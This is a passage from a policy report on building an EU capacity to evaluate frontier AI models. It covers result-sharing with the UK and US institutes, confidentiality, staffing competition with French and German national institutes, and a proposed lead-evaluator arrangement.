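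For providers, the number of separate requests may matter more than the number of test runs. A company could face requests from AISI, CAISI, INESIA, DE-AISI and the capacity at once, each with its own contract, security rules and report form. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary for every evaluation. It would state the model version, the evaluators' access, how they brought out the model's abilities, which statistics they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether it needed to run its own test.

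Evaluators could still use different methods. Christoph values this because one method may reveal a risk that another misses. Relying on a partner's results would also be safer, because a reader could see, for example, that the partner had tested a version of the model with its safeguards on.

Confidentiality may prevent an institute from sharing even a standard summary of its results. AISI and CAISI hold companies' secrets under their own agreements, and a company that trusted AISI with a result has not necessarily agreed to share it with a European regulator. CAISI's classified work is even harder to share. The EU has agreements with Britain and the United States on exchanging classified information, but they cover the EU institutions, so a consortium of laboratories and universities would presumably need separate arrangements and staff with security clearances.

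Partner governments may also not want to tell others exactly what a model can do if they use it themselves. A model that finds unknown software flaws is a danger to the public but also a useful tool for an intelligence service. Anthropic reportedly sends engineers to help the US government use its models, including in offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*.

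Relying on the UK's AISI would also leave the EU exposed to US restrictions. The US order of June 2026 applied to all foreign nationals, which on its face includes British testers. The Record reports that the US also imposed restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later withdrew them. If a similar order came during a test, AISI might have no result to share.

Specialising therefore looks best, provided the capacity keeps a small team for every main risk. Each team should be able to run a partner's tests itself, both to check the partner's results and to take over if the partner stops providing them. The capacity could begin by specialising in cybersecurity, which the Action Plan requires, and in safeguards in European languages. The EU has 24 official languages, the joint test found weaker safeguards outside English, and the British and American governments have little reason to check whether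 a model gives dangerous help in Polish or Greek.

For biological and chemical risks, the capacity could start with methods from AISI and repeat a few of its tests on each important model. The agreement with AISI should set how quickly results arrive, who may read them and whether the AI Office can use them. A partner's result would be enough to decide which model to test next, but a poor basis for a fine, because the provider could demand evidence that the partner refuses to release.

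### National institutes inside the EU

France and Germany seem willing to contribute the national know-how that the EU capacity is supposed to build on. On 17 July 2026, their governments agreed in Bonn that INESIA and DE-AISI would cooperate more closely and strengthen the AI Office's expertise. They did not specify any projects or funding, according to Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026). France's council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) wants to go further and build a European public-private ecosystem for evaluation around INESIA, according to its *AI and Cybersecurity*.

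The national institutes could supply the capacity with tests, staff and warnings. INESIA's work on systemic risks would fit well, since the capacity needs the same methods and test data. DE-AISI's work may fit less well because its first duty is to Germany's security, which remains a national responsibility. The AI Act concerns risks to the EU market as a whole, so a weakness that threatens one German power grid might be urgent for the German government without being a systemic risk under the Act.

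Government institutes will also compete with the capacity for staff, and Germany could become a strong competitor. Pralle and colleagues report that proposals for DE-AISI's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, four to five times the estimate for the capacity. They suggest turning the institute into a state-owned company that could pay more than the civil service. In *AI Security Institute* (2026), Bitkom also asks for an exemption from the rule that stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff better than federal employees.

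None of this is settled, but if it happens, an evaluator in Berlin could choose between a well-paid job in a lasting institution and a post that depends on a three-to-five-year EU grant. The capacity would struggle to compete on salary. It could instead take staff on secondment for a year or two from national institutes, where they would keep their jobs. The institutes would get them back with experience of frontier models that may otherwise be hard to obtain.

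If the national institutes formed the capacity themselves, they would bring technical staff, experience handling secrets and the involvement of two of the EU's largest governments. But INESIA is a grouping with no legal personality of its own, and DE-AISI's legal form is still undecided, so neither seems able to sign an EU grant agreement at present. LNE, Inria or a German agency would have to sign instead. BNetzA would be an awkward choice because of its enforcement role, and the BSI also has enforcement powers, in information security.

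It is also unclear whom such a body would serve. Many member states have no institute and would depend on what France and Germany chose to tell them. The directorate that helps steer INESIA exists to promote French business, which could cast doubt on a favourable report about Mistral AI even if the testers did nothing wrong.

It would be better for the national institutes to join the capacity as members than to run it. They could lend it staff and tests, while its central team signed contracts with providers and decided what to publish. Wählisch warns that without a clear division of labour, Germany risks competing assessments and confusion over who must respond to a serious threat. The same could happen across the EU.

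To prevent much of this, the AI Office, the capacity and the national institutes could agree on one lead evaluator for each new model, which would negotiate access and run the main tests. For a Mistral model, the lead should be outside France. The others could send the lead questions and receive its summary, with the provider's consent. A national institute could still test the model separately if its government had a security reason.
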